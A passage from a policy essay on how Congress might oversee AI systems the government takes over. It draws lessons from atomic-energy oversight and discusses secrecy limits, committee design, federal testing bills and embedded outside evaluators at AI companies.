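The law would also need to specify who could reverse the transfer. Presidents gave the bombs back to the military in stages without a vote in Congress. Requiring Congress to approve any return of AI systems to military control would keep presidents from doing the same. It would also slow the government down in a second emergency, so Congress would probably have to allow returns of a few weeks without its approval.

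### Secrecy with an end date

Restricted Data had no expiry date. From 1954 the law required the Commission to keep reviewing it, but nothing became public unless officials decided to release it. An AI law could instead end secrecy after, say, two years unless an official renewed it and gave written reasons. This rule could sensibly apply first to the existence of a program, its legal basis, its cost and the standards officials use to review models. The administration's framework for reviewing AI models before release, still unpublished in mid-October 2026, would be an obvious candidate.

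Details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon need to stay secret longer, because nobody can take them back after publication. Identifying these details would take many skilled reviewers, and overworked reviewers might renew the secrecy of everything in bulk. To discourage this, the law could limit how many times one official could renew the same secret before a different agency had to agree.

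Congress already has some power to publish secrets, but seems reluctant to use it. The Senate Intelligence Committee may disclose classified information over the President's objection once the full Senate has had a chance to act, but by 2008 it apparently had never done so (Kaiser 2008, *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*). Senators can expect blame if they publish a secret and something goes wrong, while few people will notice if they don't publish it. If secrecy lapsed automatically, officials who wanted to keep something secret would have to decide to extend the secrecy and defend that decision.

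### Could Congress rebuild the Joint Committee?

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 11 attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or one strong committee in each chamber that could authorize and fund programs. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have kept Congress from adjourning until it had adopted one of these plans.

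Congress adopted neither plan. The Congressional Research Service records that the Senate left the joint committee out of its reorganization in October 2004, and that both chambers left it out of the intelligence bills they passed that month. Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* calls the idea "a non-starter". Congressional leaders did not believe the atomic committee's strength came from combining the two chambers. They also rejected the other plan, which would have taken power from the appropriations committees. "That ain't gonna happen. I mean, get real," said Pete Hoekstra, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and would have gained power under that plan.

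Since the 1970s, the intelligence committees' founding rules have entitled them to be "fully and currently informed", the Joint Committee's best-known legal right, in the same words Congress used in 1946. This right evidently did not give them the Joint Committee's influence, since the 9/11 Commission still found their oversight dysfunctional. A senior Senate aide told Roll Call that one staff member on the Appropriations Committee could overturn an intelligence committee's decision, so officials had a strong incentive to bypass the intelligence committee.

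The Joint Committee had other advantages that a new law could not easily restore. It had sole jurisdiction over its subject, and it could threaten legislative vetoes, which the Supreme Court later ruled out in *Chadha*. Most members of Congress knew little about atomic energy and deferred to the committee's judgment, whereas AI already affects the work of nearly every committee. The same party controlled both the House and the Senate the whole time the Joint Committee existed, so nobody knows how it would have handled divided control of Congress.

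The joint committee's power also depended on officials who were willing to give way. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reorganized her staff without the approval the committee expected. Some members were annoyed, but others admired her, and the reorganization went ahead. Presidents now claim executive privilege more confidently, and an agency head who defied a new joint committee could probably count on White House support.

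Congress can replace part of the legislative veto with its power over spending. Either chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill, and a President cannot veto that refusal. Appropriators can also attach detailed instructions and demands for reports. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that they placed 60 extra reporting requirements on the Department of Homeland Security through a single year's bill. But reports take time to write, and Congress has less financial leverage over privately funded AI systems.

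### One committee or several?

Even if Congress could rebuild the Joint Committee, it might not want to. Kaiser sets out the case for a single committee on intelligence. Officials might be more open with a small group, fewer people could leak, and the public would know which members were responsible. The case against is that if the one committee became too friendly with the agency it oversaw, as the Joint Committee largely had by the 1960s, Congress would have no second committee to notice.

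Several committees would let members with different interests ask questions. For AI, the armed services committees could examine military uses while the commerce committees looked at the effects on companies and consumers. If several committees had overseen atomic energy, Stuart Symington would not have had to join the Joint Committee to learn where the military kept its atomic weapons abroad.

Presidents have long objected that too many overseers cause leaks. In 1980, at the executive branch's request, Congress cut the number of committees that receive reports of covert operations from eight to two. The worry is reasonable, but members of small committees leak too, as Edwin Johnson did on television in 1949.

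Delay is a stronger objection. If a stolen model were spreading, officials could not brief six committees before acting. A law could let them tell a few leaders immediately and give the other committees the same information within, say, ten days. The committees could then stop or change later actions, but not prevent the first decision.

The intelligence committees offer a partial compromise, because each reserves seats for members of the appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees. Those members can bring other concerns into a small group, though secrecy rules may prevent them from telling their colleagues what they learn. Congress would also have to choose between rotating members, which makes it harder for them to grow close to an agency, and letting them stay long enough to understand it. The 9/11 Commission preferred indefinite terms, and the Senate removed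 term limits for its Intelligence Committee.

### Who would test the systems?

Committees also need people who can judge technical claims independently. The Joint Committee had an unusually large staff, but it borrowed experts from the agencies it oversaw, and its staff director campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. Congress could instead rely more on the Government Accountability Office, its own auditing agency. Kaiser lists giving the office clearer powers to audit the Central Intelligence Agency as one alternative to a joint committee. To audit AI, the office would need access to the systems themselves. It would also need specialists, whom companies could hire away at much higher pay.

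Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the executive branch to test advanced AI. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to do this. Companies could not deploy a model commercially until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* says developers might have to provide code, weights and training data on request. A company that refused to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That page shows no progress on the bill since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

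The bill would give government experts an independent look at the models, which they mostly lack now. But it would put the safety regulator inside the Department of Energy, which also promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. In 2024 the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a separate bill, proposed that Congress recognize the department's "leading role" in making the most of AI's potential. An official who found a serious fault in a model could delay a program run by colleagues in the same department.

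The best argument for the department is its expertise. According to the same 2024 bill, more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers work at 17 national laboratories, some of which have classified computers. The Atomic Energy Commission's officials made a similar argument for their dual role. A separate AI regulator could borrow laboratory staff for particular tests while keeping its own budget and making the final decision. It would take longer to set up, and its borrowed experts would eventually return to an employer that wanted the technology to succeed.

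The Energy Department program could also make a takeover easier. If the department had already collected the weights of the leading models for testing, a President could order it to keep using them in an emergency. A law that lets the department collect weights should limit how long it may hold them and what else it may do with them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes as a new cabinet-level agency to regulate advanced AI. That would separate regulation from the Energy Department's research, but it would not make the regulator independent of the President, who can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will. A President who had taken control of AI could therefore also choose the person judging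 whether it was safe to give that control back.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A condition like this suits a safety pause better than an arbitrary date. But a President could prolong the pause by leaving the regulator's posts empty, or end it early by approving weak rules. Congress could set a date for a public vote on whether the regulator had met the condition, although the sponsors might reasonably fear that companies would wait for the date and lobby.

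Both bills mainly concern what developers may build or release. Neither includes a full plan for returning systems the government has seized, so Congress would still need to write the rules on transfers, records and secrecy.

AI companies have begun voluntarily letting outside experts work inside them. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

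These evaluators come closest to the outside technical staff that Congress lacked in 1946. They can learn before a crisis how a model behaves, and could later tell Congress whether a civilian agency was able to run it safely. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but unlike those examiners, the evaluators have no legal powers and rely on agreements with the companies. If the government took over a company's models, it could end the evaluators' access.

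Congress could give some evaluators the right to stay after a government takeover and report to its committees. They would need security clearances, which would let the executive branch exclude its critics unless someone outside the agency could review a denied clearance. Evaluators who spent years inside one company might also come to share its view of what was safe. Regular rotation would help, but it would replace people just as they had learned how the systems worked.
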